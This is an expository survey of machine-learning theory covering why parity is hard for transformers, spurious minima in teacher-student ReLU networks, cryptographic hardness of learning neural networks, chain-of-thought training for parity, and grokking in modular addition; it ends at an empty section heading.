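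The experiments fit this account. In networks that had learned parity, the loss became steadily more sensitive to changes in the weights as the input grew from 4 to 30 bits. For majority and the first bit, the effect was orders of magnitude weaker and hardly depended on length. In the successful runs at 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly, and its sensitivity to weight changes rose at the same moment. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the table of a random 10-bit function and let them fill in the rest, which produced functions with lower average sensitivity than the originals. The loss of new networks trained on these completed functions was less sensitive to weight changes than that of networks trained on the originals.

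None of this proves that training must fail. The successful runs show that gradient descent can reach fragile weights, at least on short inputs. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorems describe the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it, and hold only in the limit of long inputs.

### The full sensitivity profile

The first-bit function has a lower average sensitivity than majority, but majority has many inputs of sensitivity 0 and first-bit has none. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) studies the whole sensitivity profile, which lists how many inputs have each sensitivity. Under its definition, a transformer recognises a function if there is a fixed margin ξ > 0 such that, at every input length, the output is at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0. A transformer whose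 output shrinks towards 0 as inputs get longer therefore does not count.

Their first result covers layer normalisation with ε above zero, as in practice. Each layer can amplify a difference by a factor of at most about 1/√ε. This limit doesn't depend on the input length N, so the effect of flipping one bit still shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Once that effect is smaller than 2ξ, flipping one bit can't change the answer, so the network can compute only constant functions.

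This bound excludes majority as well as parity, but only for very long inputs, so it is consistent with transformers learning majority well. With two layers, a margin of 1/2 and the common setting ε = 0.00001, it excludes no function on inputs shorter than about 10 billion bits, if its other constants equal 1.

With ε = 0, the amplification has no upper limit, and the main theorem applies. Let D be the number of entries in each vector and L the number of layers. If the weights are uniformly random within a bounded region, then with probability 1 the network has at least

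N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N. Weights that recognise a function with fewer such inputs therefore have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Parity and the first bit have no inputs of sensitivity 0, so the theorem excludes both. Majority has almost 2^N of them, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its weights have positive volume.

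The proof uses the fact that layer normalisation amplifies strongly only if all D entries of a vector are nearly equal. For random weights this requires D − 1 coincidences at once, so its probability falls rapidly as the required amplification increases. When D is large enough compared with L, the probabilities of sufficient amplification have a finite sum over all lengths N. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, sufficient amplification then almost surely occurs at only finitely many lengths.

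To test the prediction, Kövér and colleagues made 500 transformers with each of four methods of drawing random weights and measured their sensitivity on strings of 100 bits. On most strings, the sensitivity was 0 or close to it. A function chosen at random from all those on 100 bits has, on average, only one input of sensitivity 0 among its 2^100 inputs, so the rarity of sensitive functions does not explain the result. The networks had a small positive ε, so the experiment supports the general bias but not specifically the theorem for ε = 0.

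They also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. All the transformers trained on majority or the first bit learned the function perfectly. Those trained on parity became more sensitive on some inputs but never reached the correct sensitivity profile. This failure does not show that volume is the cause, because fully connected networks already fail to learn the parity of 50 bits, and the nearly uninformative gradient is enough to explain that failure.

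### From random weights to unlearnable functions

Kövér and colleagues prove that almost no weights recognise parity or the first bit with a fixed margin at every large input length. They call these functions provably unlearnable on long enough inputs, but the theorem does not involve training data, a loss or training steps, so connecting it with learning requires a further argument.

Their argument is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and adjusts it to fit the data. Any set of weights that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Guess and check works this way, but gradient descent moves the weights. In the earlier regression example, a random guess has no chance of hitting the line of solutions, yet gradient descent moves straight toward it.

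Training may never land exactly on a set of weights with zero volume, but it does not need to when the input length is fixed. Suppose a transformer computes the parity of 100 bits with every output safely beyond the margin, and its layer normalisation never divides by zero. Small enough changes to its weights then leave all 2^100 answers correct, so the weights that work at this length have positive volume. The volume can be zero only when the same weights must work at every length.

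The theorem excludes the first-bit function for the same reason as parity, but the trained networks learned the first-bit function perfectly at 100 bits. The theorem therefore cannot explain why they failed to learn parity in the same experiment. Average sensitivity does distinguish the two functions, since it is 100 for parity and 1 for the first-bit function.

The guarantee cannot apply to ordinary networks at this length. For a network with six layers and vectors of 512 entries, its formula gives about N^37.6 inputs of sensitivity 0. Up to about 310 bits, this is more than the total number of inputs, 2^N, so the guarantee can hold only for longer inputs, though how much longer is unknown. Kövér and colleagues say that the threshold may lie beyond the lengths that arise in practice.

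If the theorem applies to trained weights, a transformer that has learned the first-bit function will eventually fail on some much longer input. Chiang and Cholak had already seen such failures. In their hand-built network for this function, the share of attention on the first bit is e^c/(e^c + n − 1), where c is a constant set by the weights. With c = 5, this share falls from 60 per cent at n = 100 to 1.5 per cent at n = 10,000. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixes the problem, and it also helped with longer inputs in machine translation. The theorem does not cover this fix, because it assumes weights that stay the same at every length. According to Hahn and Rofin's analysis, the same scaling in the first layer would not make parity any less fragile.

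### Which functions carry over to longer inputs

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories' predictions with their own test results on longer inputs. They counted a task as a success if at least one of the 135 networks trained on it scored above 90 per cent at every tested length up to 256, on an accuracy scale where guessing scores zero.

The best predictor of whether transformers succeed on longer inputs was whether the task can be written in C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count how many positions so far satisfy some condition and compare the counts. Any C-RASP program can be turned into a transformer. Majority is easy to write in C-RASP because the program only has to compare the number of ones with the number of zeros. Parity is impossible to write because C-RASP can't find the remainder when a count is divided by two. The C-RASP rule was right for 13 of 16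 tasks. The next best theory was right for 10, the same as predicting failure every time.

Two of C-RASP's three errors were on tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth. C-RASP programs exist for these tasks, but the networks failed on them. The third error was on a task that required finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copying what followed it. C-RASP cannot express this task because its counts give all positions equal weight. Real attention can pick out a position by its content, and networks with 5 of the 27 combinations succeeded.

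Altabaa and colleagues also tested the rule that a function is hard to learn if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The rule applies to only six of the tasks, and it correctly predicted the outcome for five, including parity. It wrongly predicted success on binary addition. Predicting success on all six would have been right for four, so this is modest evidence for the rule.

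C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers fail on parity, but its explanation may be wrong. It describes what transformers can compute, whereas the networks trained on 8 bits could not even fit parity on their training data. Altabaa and colleagues therefore suspect that sensitivity is closer to the real cause. Neither theory explains the large effect of position encodings. No single encoding worked for every task the group tested.

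### Writing out the steps

The same study tested five pretrained language models, and none could reliably compute the parity of 128 bits when it had to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do so when it was free to write out its reasoning first, a method known as chain of thought.

Parity is easier for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps, because it can keep a running answer. For the input 1011, the parities of the first one, two, three and four bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means odd. Each value depends only on the previous value and the next input bit, so every step is a parity of two bits and has sensitivity 2, however long the input is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to produce these running parities, and its weights were only slightly fragile even at about 300 bits.

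If only some of the bits are relevant, the network also has to discover which ones. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared training with and without written steps on this problem. Suppose the first, second and fourth of five bits are relevant. For the input 01010, the training sequence without steps contains only the input and the answer, 0. With steps, it also contains the running parities 0 and 1 before the answer.

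Wen and colleagues study the parity of k relevant bits out of n, with k smaller than n by a few logarithmic factors. They prove that a one-layer transformer can represent this function without written intermediate steps. But if it has too few weights to store about nk bits, and training passes over the data only a fixed number of times, it needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance. With written steps, roughly n examples and a constant number of training updates are enough, given suitable initial weights.

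Intermediate steps help because they create correlations that a gradient can detect. No single input bit is correlated with the final answer, but given the current running parity, the next one depends on exactly one input bit. Training first strengthens the connection to that bit, and attention at each step then concentrates almost entirely on it. In experiments with 30 input bits and a four-layer transformer, the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with k without intermediate steps and linearly with them.

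The lower bound holds only when memory is limited. Gaussian elimination avoids it by storing about n² bits, and the theorem does not apply to transformers with many more weights than its memory limit allows.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, arrange the steps as a tree instead. They write bits as +1 and −1, multiply the k relevant bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. With k = 32, this takes 31 multiplications on five levels. Their one-layer transformer has a fixed feed-forward function that turns an average of 1 or −1 into 1 and an average of 0 into −1. When attention averages two values, this function outputs their product, so training only has to find the right pair for each step.

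A transformer can learn parity in one gradient step if it is given the correct earlier values at each point during training, a method called teacher forcing. The gradient contains averages of the product of the desired result and two candidate inputs. This product is always 1 for the right pair and averages nearly zero for other pairs. Kim and Suzuki prove that slightly more than d² examples are enough for inputs of d bits, ignoring constants.

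Without teacher forcing, the network builds on its own earlier outputs, so errors accumulate. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that uses random unlabelled inputs to detect when a level of the tree is still untrained, and sets everything above that level to zero. With this filter and weights rounded to whole numbers, the network learns one level per gradient step and needs log₂ k steps in total. The loss still compares every intermediate value with the correct one, so this is a form of intermediate supervision, which trains the network on the steps as well as the final answer.

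In experiments with 64-bit inputs and 32 relevant bits, a network trained only on the final answer never did better than a constant output of zero. Training on the intermediate values without teacher forcing or the filter reduced errors in the steps but did not improve the final answer. With either teacher forcing or the filter, the network solved the task.

The theoretical comparison with training on the final answer alone is less informative for 64-bit inputs. Kim and Suzuki's lower bound allows the errors in the gradients to be as misleading as possible, and their proof that written steps help assumes more than d^11 examples, where d is the number of input bits. For 64 bits, d^11 is 2^66, four times the number of possible inputs.

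Both sets of theorems also assume that whoever prepares the training data already knows the relevant bits, since writing the correct steps requires knowing them. The steps therefore reveal most of the answer. In Wen and colleagues' format, each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates for the bit used at each step, so a learner that checked every candidate would need only about a dozen examples to identify all the relevant bits out of 30.

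## Training a network toward a solution known to exist

In teacher–student training, researchers choose the weights of one network, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. A student with the teacher's architecture can represent the target because it could have the same weights. If the researchers also compute the expected loss exactly, over a known distribution of inputs, then limited data can't cause error either, and any error that remains must come from training failing to find the right weights.

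Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a very simple version. The teacher has k neurons and computes

ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x) + … + ReLU(vₖ·x),

where the weight vectors v have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The student is a sum of n such neurons with trainable weight vectors, and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. The loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs. When n = k, it is zero only if the student has the teacher's weight vectors, in any order.

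### Spurious minima

The stationary points where gradient descent can stop include local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. Saddles can slow training, but a run from random weights almost never ends exactly at one. A local minimum is spurious if the loss is lower somewhere else. Gradient descent with small steps cannot leave a spurious minimum, because no small step lowers the loss.

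Safran and Shamir proved that their problem has spurious minima, although they could not solve the equations for them. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with a loss well above zero, and then showed that a true minimum must be close by. Let ε be the length of the gradient at that point, λ the smallest curvature in any direction, and B a limit on how fast the curvature changes. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

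−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is tiny, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. It is spurious because the loss cannot fall to zero within that distance. A program checked these conditions with guaranteed precision for every k from 6 to 20, with n = k. The result also holds for more inputs. When there are many inputs, it holds for nearly all randomly drawn teachers, because random vectors are then almost perpendicular.

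To see how often training ends at these minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths.

| Teacher neurons | Stuck, student of equal width | Stuck, one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% |

When both networks had 20 neurons, 94 per cent of runs got stuck. No runs got stuck when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, for student widths of up to 20.

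The stuck students were still fairly accurate. For the 20-neuron teacher, their average loss was 0.033, whereas a network that always gave the teacher's average output would have a loss of about 3.4. The students therefore missed only about 1 per cent of the variation in the teacher's output. By contrast, a network that fails to learn parity does no better than chance.

### A neuron that points the wrong way

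In the minimum that Safran and Shamir found for six neurons, five of the student's neurons nearly copy five of the teacher's. If each teacher neuron reads a single input with weight 1, these five student neurons each have a weight of 0.99 on the correct input, but also an unwanted weight of 0.31 on the first input. The sixth should have a weight of 1 on the first input, but its weight is −0.60.

The other neurons can compensate because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. A neuron that points opposite to the correct direction computes |z|/2 − z/2, so only its second term is wrong. The second terms of all the neurons add up to a linear function that depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so five slightly tilted neurons can correct most of the sixth neuron's error. In the example, the six weights on the first input add up to 0.94, close to the correct total of 1.

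Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that this compensation cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the backward neuron around. They grouped the minima into families by the number of backward neurons. Each family has its own loss value, so the final losses of many runs cluster around a few values.

### Why extra neurons help

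Suppose we split one neuron with weight vector w into two neurons with weight vector w/2 each. The network's output does not change. We then move the halves apart, to w/2 + u and w/2 − u. On an input with w·x = 2 and u·x = 0.3, they output 1.3 and 0.7, which still add up to 2. On an input with w·x = 0.2 and the same u·x, they output 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.4 instead of the original neuron's 0.2. Moving the halves apart therefore raises their total output only for inputs near the boundary where the original neuron switches on.

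If the student's output is too low there, on a suitable average, this change lowers the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved. The gradient at the starting point is therefore still zero, but the point is now a saddle. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that splitting one neuron turns spurious minima into saddles in this way. Their theorem requires a condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, which they checked in experiments.

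Extra neurons do not simplify the loss landscape everywhere. Safran and colleagues show that the loss is convex near each solution when the student and teacher networks have equal width, but with even one extra student neuron, it is not convex in any region around a solution, however small. The solutions are also no longer isolated points, because two student neurons can split the output of one teacher neuron between them in any proportion.

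The wider network can also have new spurious minima that do not come from splitting a neuron. Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Backward neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target learned) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
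| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs ended in other states. Adding one extra neuron eliminated the minima with a single backward neuron, but those with two or more remained. The exact rates seem to depend on how the runs are done. In a separate comparison of training methods by Huang and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent with two extra neurons succeeded in only 77.5 per cent of runs. When training also changed the output weights, 99.5 per cent succeeded.

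Extra width may also make a random start more likely to be close to a solution. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) proves this for sufficiently wide networks with one input and one output. In its experiments with several architectures, wider students needed fewer training steps.

### When extra width is not enough

For some teachers, widening the student never removes every spurious minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which every student with three or more neurons has a spurious minimum. The theorem does not give the probability that training ends there, which could still be small for wide students.

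Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that adding a linear skip connection, a small change to the architecture, can help. The connection adds a trainable linear function of the input directly to the output. Since ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z), it can completely correct the error of a backward neuron, so the other neurons don't have to tilt. Suppose the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a single plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They show that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights then has zero loss. The theorem does not establish whether this also holds when the weight vectors do not lie in a plane.

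In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of teacher affects how often the student succeeds. They used teachers with 2 to 16 neurons and 2 to 16 inputs, and trained all the student's weights and constants. Students most often learned teachers whose weight vectors pointed in very different directions and whose output weights were half +1 and half −1. Students succeeded least often when the teacher's weight vectors all lay within a narrow cone and its output weights were all +1. Success was rarer with more teacher neurons and more common with more inputs.

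Many failures in these experiments occurred because a neuron's boundary moved outside the region containing the training examples, leaving the neuron either off for all of them or on for all of them. This cannot happen with unlimited Gaussian data. A neuron that is always off has no gradient, and one that is always on adds only a linear function. Neurons that started with the wrong output sign often left the region. When Sandbrink and colleagues trained the output weights faster and the hidden neurons' constants more slowly, fewer neurons left the region and more students succeeded. Switching to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not help.

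### Targets that no efficient method can learn

Better starting weights can also prevent these failures. Safran and colleagues cite a method by Zhong and colleagues that estimates the teacher's weights by other means, then runs gradient descent from that estimate. Perpendicular teachers are therefore hard to learn by gradient descent from random weights, but not by every method. Other small networks are much harder to learn.

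Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, hide a parity in the output weights of a network with one hidden layer. With two relevant inputs, the network has four neurons and computes

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) / √2.

The output is positive if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. For example, it is 1.41 on the input (1, 2) and −1.41 on (−1, 2). In the general version, k of the d inputs are relevant, and the network has one neuron for each of the 2^k patterns of their signs. For ReLU neurons, k is even. Each neuron's output weight is +1 or −1, depending on whether its pattern has an even or odd number of minus signs, so changing the sign of any relevant input changes the sign of the output.

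With 100 inputs, 10 of them relevant, the network has 1,024 neurons and there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible targets. As with parities on bits, any two targets have zero correlation, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is nearly zero for most targets.

If the target network has m neurons, a statistical-query learner restricted to correlations with the label needs either a number of queries that grows as d to a power proportional to log m, or answers so precise that estimating them from samples would take a similarly large number of examples. When m grows with d, this is more than any polynomial in d. Gradient descent on the squared loss is such a learner, so the bound applies whatever the size of the network it trains.

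The theorem does not formally cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a similar theorem for stochastic gradient descent, without further assumptions, would settle whether P equals NP, because Abbe and Sandon's specially designed networks can carry out any efficient learning algorithm during training.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove a result about every efficient algorithm, including methods that do not use gradients. They assume that learning with rounding, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to find a secret list of whole numbers, s, from examples. Each example consists of a random list a and the remainder of a·s after division by a fixed number, rounded to a coarser scale. Elimination would find s if the remainders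 were not rounded, much as it finds a parity, but researchers know of no efficient method for the rounded version. Some encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on this problem being hard.

The inputs of this problem are discrete, so the proof has to convert them into Gaussian ones. If the inputs are bits, each 1 can be replaced with a random positive number and each 0 with a random negative number. A network can recover the bits with steep ramps that rise from 0 to 1 around zero. A ramp gives an intermediate value when its input is very close to zero, so the network includes neurons that suppress the output when this happens. Anyone can compute the label of a converted example from the original label without knowing the secret. An efficient algorithm for learning these networks could therefore be used to attack the cryptographic problem.

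Chen and colleagues require only a small average error, and the difficulty is computing time rather than the shortage of samples that makes networks with narrow spikes hard to learn. They prove without a cryptographic assumption a separate bound for statistical-query algorithms.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a similar result for one hidden layer when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The target is a zigzag wave that varies along a single secret direction, which a sum of ReLUs can reproduce exactly over any limited range. The wave repeats so often that predicting it requires a very accurate guess at the direction. A fast learning algorithm that did even slightly better than a constant output would imply a fast quantum algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, which involves finding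 short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points). The paper leaves open whether some very fragile algorithm could succeed when the noise is exponentially small.

None of these theorems rules out success on natural data. They are worst-case results whose proofs use targets containing a hidden parity, a secret key or a secret direction, and there is no obvious reason why the function from photographs to labels should contain one. Some other targets can be learned efficiently, such as networks with one hidden layer whose weight vectors are close enough to perpendicular. The proofs also need networks that grow with the number of inputs. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth without constant terms, in time polynomial in the number of inputs if the network's size and the required accuracy are fixed. Independent Gaussian inputs also carry no information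 about the target, whereas natural inputs may, as in Daniely and Malach's parity examples.

### Starting near exact weights

Researchers can also write down exact weights for a known algorithm and test how close to those weights training must start to succeed. Nye and Saxe did this in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) for parity on 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. Their network combines neighbouring bits in pairs, then does the same with the results, and so on, so its size grows only linearly with the number of bits. They added Gaussian noise to the exact weights and trained the network from the noisy weights.

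With a little noise, the error fell to zero, so the exact weights are at a minimum that training can reach from nearby. With more noise, the network did not learn parity. In a second version, Nye and Saxe trained only the weights that are non-zero in the exact solution, which gave the network the correct wiring and left only the values of those weights to learn. Training then succeeded from somewhat further away but still failed from typical random weights.

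The other test was the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of n numbers into waves of different frequencies. Every output is a weighted sum of all n inputs, so a single-layer network needs n² weights. The fast Fourier transform gets the same result by combining numbers in pairs over log₂ n layers, with two non-zero weights per neuron. For n = 32, this takes about 320 non-zero weights instead of 1,024.

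Because the network has no activation functions, Nye and Saxe could compute the exact gradient of the expected loss, as if they had infinite training data. They penalized large weights so that training would tend to set unnecessary ones to zero. Training found the fast version when it started near the exact weights. From other starting points, the network kept many more non-zero weights, and setting even the smallest of them to zero increased the error.

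The parity network did not learn its target. Deep linear networks can learn the Fourier transform with dense weights, but training did not find the fast algorithm. A theorem that a deep network can compute a function efficiently therefore does not imply that a trained network will do so.

### Compiled graph algorithms

Neural compilation turns a computer program into network weights that carry it out. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, used it to study algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Their graph attention network keeps a vector for every node and updates all the vectors at once, using attention restricted to each node's neighbours. They trained it on three algorithms:

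- Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of a starting node, then all of their neighbours, and so on.
- Bellman–Ford finds the shortest paths from a starting node by repeatedly updating every node's distance using its neighbours' distances.
- Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then goes back to try the next branch, so each move depends on the earlier ones.

The first two algorithms can process many nodes in parallel. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled both into networks with about 500 weights. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node's vector has four entries: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path and its own label. Attention selects the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance.

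The table shows the average accuracy of trained networks when tested on graph sizes they were not trained on. In the standard setting, the networks also learn to predict traces, which record the algorithm's intermediate states.

| Training | Breadth-first search | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| With standard traces | 94.82% | 86.59% | 11.82% |
| Without traces | 98.74% | 90.14% | 16.49% |

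Saldyt and Kambhampati ran two further experiments to check whether the traces explain the difference. Breadth-first search still reached 92.90 per cent accuracy with traces that visit one neighbour at a time, which make the training sequences much longer. Depth-first search reached 11.66 per cent with simpler traces. From these results, they propose that gradient descent is best at learning shallow parallel algorithms and has more trouble with deep ones whose steps must happen in order.

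The evidence for this is limited. Only one of the three algorithms is sequential, and it is also the only one not shown in compiled form, so its failure might partly reflect what the architecture can represent. The networks also reached about 99 per cent on depth-first search at the graph sizes used in training, so training found a function that works at those sizes but does not carry over to others. That is a different problem from a spurious minimum with a high loss. A parallel algorithm can also be hard to learn, as with Nye and Saxe's parity network, which needs only five levels of pairs for 32 bits.

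Even the successful networks did not follow the compiled algorithms closely. They predicted the traces accurately only for the first few steps, and their attention patterns soon diverged from the compiled ones. Training on intermediate steps, which makes parity much easier to learn, slightly lowered accuracy for all three algorithms. Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained the small 500-weight architecture from 1,024 random starts. The best Bellman–Ford network reached 88.77 per cent accuracy, even with changes to the architecture that make the compiled solution easier to express.

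Training that started from the compiled weights lowered the average accuracy from 100 per cent to just over 80 per cent, and the results varied widely with the order of the training examples. In Nye and Saxe's experiments, by contrast, training returned the network to the exact solution after a small disturbance. A network can give only correct answers and still have a loss above zero, so gradient descent may keep changing its weights and eventually make its answers worse.

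## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

Continued training can also improve a network that already answers every training example correctly. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. Nine o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. In general, the task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after division by p, written (a + b) mod p.

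There are p² possible pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97. Researchers train the network on a random share of them and test it on the rest. Each number is represented as a list of p bits with a single 1, whose position identifies the number, so the inputs don't show that 5 comes just before 6. The network gives each of the p possible answers a score and predicts the one with the highest score.

### A late jump in test accuracy

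In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of this kind. The networks soon fitted all the training pairs but failed on the others. After many more passes over the same data, accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced the same effect in about the simplest network that can do the task. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and it trains by plain gradient descent on the squared loss without a regulariser. With 49 per cent of the pairs in the training set, the test loss rose while the network memorised those pairs and peaked just before test accuracy jumped. When the training set is too small, the jump never happens. Regularisers and adaptive optimisers make the jump happen earlier and reduce the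 number of pairs required.

The late jump depends on the table having a pattern, since no learner can predict the missing entries of a random table. A pattern can be too hard to learn even when a short formula defines it. Gromov reports that neither transformers nor ordinary networks generalised on (a³ + ab² + b) mod p, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of the table.

### Numbers as angles

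On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Turning numbers into angles replaces addition with rotation, and taking the remainder needs no separate step because a full turn changes nothing.

A network can add modulo 12 using waves. Let A and B be the angles of the two inputs. Suppose a hidden neuron's weights give it cos A + cos B, which it squares. The result contains 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), and the first of these waves depends on the sum of the inputs. Neurons with shifted waves supply the matching sine. The output layer can then give each answer q the score cos(A + B − 30°q), plus some unwanted terms. Ignoring those terms, the correct answer to 5 + 9, which is 2, scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

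The right answer stands out more clearly if other neurons multiply all the angles by 2, 3, 4 or 5. These multipliers are the frequencies of the waves. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer's scores largely cancel out.

| Answer to 5 + 9 | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 |
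| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For p = 97 there are 48 such frequencies, so the right answer scores 48 and every wrong one scores −0.5. Researchers call this rule the Fourier solution, after Fourier analysis, the method of writing a function as a sum of waves.

Gromov wrote down weights for the Fourier solution and found approximately the same pattern in trained networks. Each wave has a phase, which is how far it is shifted. In Gromov's weights, the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave. This aligns the wanted terms across all neurons, while the unwanted terms have random phases and cancel when there are many neurons.

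He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all the pairs for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. A neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and all of them grow at first. The one that comes to dominate usually starts out strong, with its phases nearly aligned, because good alignment speeds up growth and growth speeds up alignment.

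He and colleagues then replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other activation functions. The network still made no errors with the absolute value or the square, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing. The method therefore needs an activation function that, like the square, treats positive and negative sums partly alike.

In this network, both inputs share the same weights, so some unwanted terms do not cancel. He et al. show that, for squared sums, these terms leave peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the main peak. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the highest score is at 14, with smaller peaks at 10 and 18.

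### How many pairs each regime needs

The waves are features that the network creates during training. This happens in the feature-learning regime, where the hidden weights change enough to produce new features. In the kernel regime, the hidden features barely change from their random starting values, so training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. The prediction for a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel.

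*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes grokking to a late move from the first regime to the second. Its first theorem shows that, for some constant C > 0, a network with fixed features trained on fewer than Cp² pairs has an expected squared loss at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. To do better, it must see at least a fixed fraction of the whole addition table, however large p is.

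The proof uses symmetry, as Abbe and Boix-Adserà's proof for parities does. A randomly initialised network learns the addition table exactly as well as any table made by shuffling the names of the inputs and answers. A kernel method trained on n pairs can only return combinations of n functions, one for each training pair. If n is much smaller than p², these combinations cannot approximate most of the shuffled tables, so they cannot approximate the real one. Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that a moderately wide network in the kernel regime can fit its training data in a version of the task where it judges whether a proposed sum is right. The kernel regime thus allows a perfect fit with poor generalisation, as in the early stage of grokking.

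The second theorem covers networks that fit the training pairs with a large margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. To make margins comparable, the weights are rescaled until the largest is 1. If the width is at least 8p and grows no faster than p, and the margin is proportional to p, the error rate on all pairs is at most about

√(p^(5/3) / n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of pairs needed therefore grows as p^(5/3) instead of p². For p = 97, p^(5/3) is 2,048, or 22 per cent of the 9,409 pairs. For p = 997 it is about 99,500, or 10 per cent of 994,009.

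These figures show how the requirement grows, but not where the jump occurs. Neither theorem gives its constants, so the theorems do not prove that 2,048 pairs are too few for a kernel method at p = 97. Even with all constants set to 1, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 47 per cent when p = 97 and n = 9,409. For it to guarantee at most 10 per cent error from half the pairs, p would have to be about 8 million. The kernel theorem also concerns squared loss, which can be high because a network's scores are badly scaled, even when the network ranks the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether the same limit holds for accuracy.

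Their experiments support the account more directly. The measured kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, and then it changed drastically. Smaller initial weights shortened the delay and could remove it altogether, because the network then had to change its features before it could fit anything, but generalisation took longer in total. Networks trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which would be 4,096 for p = 97, learned the rule. The evidence that gradient descent reaches the kind of solution the second theorem requires is experimental, and Mohamadi and colleagues obtained it with a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

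### Cleaning up a rule or moving to another solution

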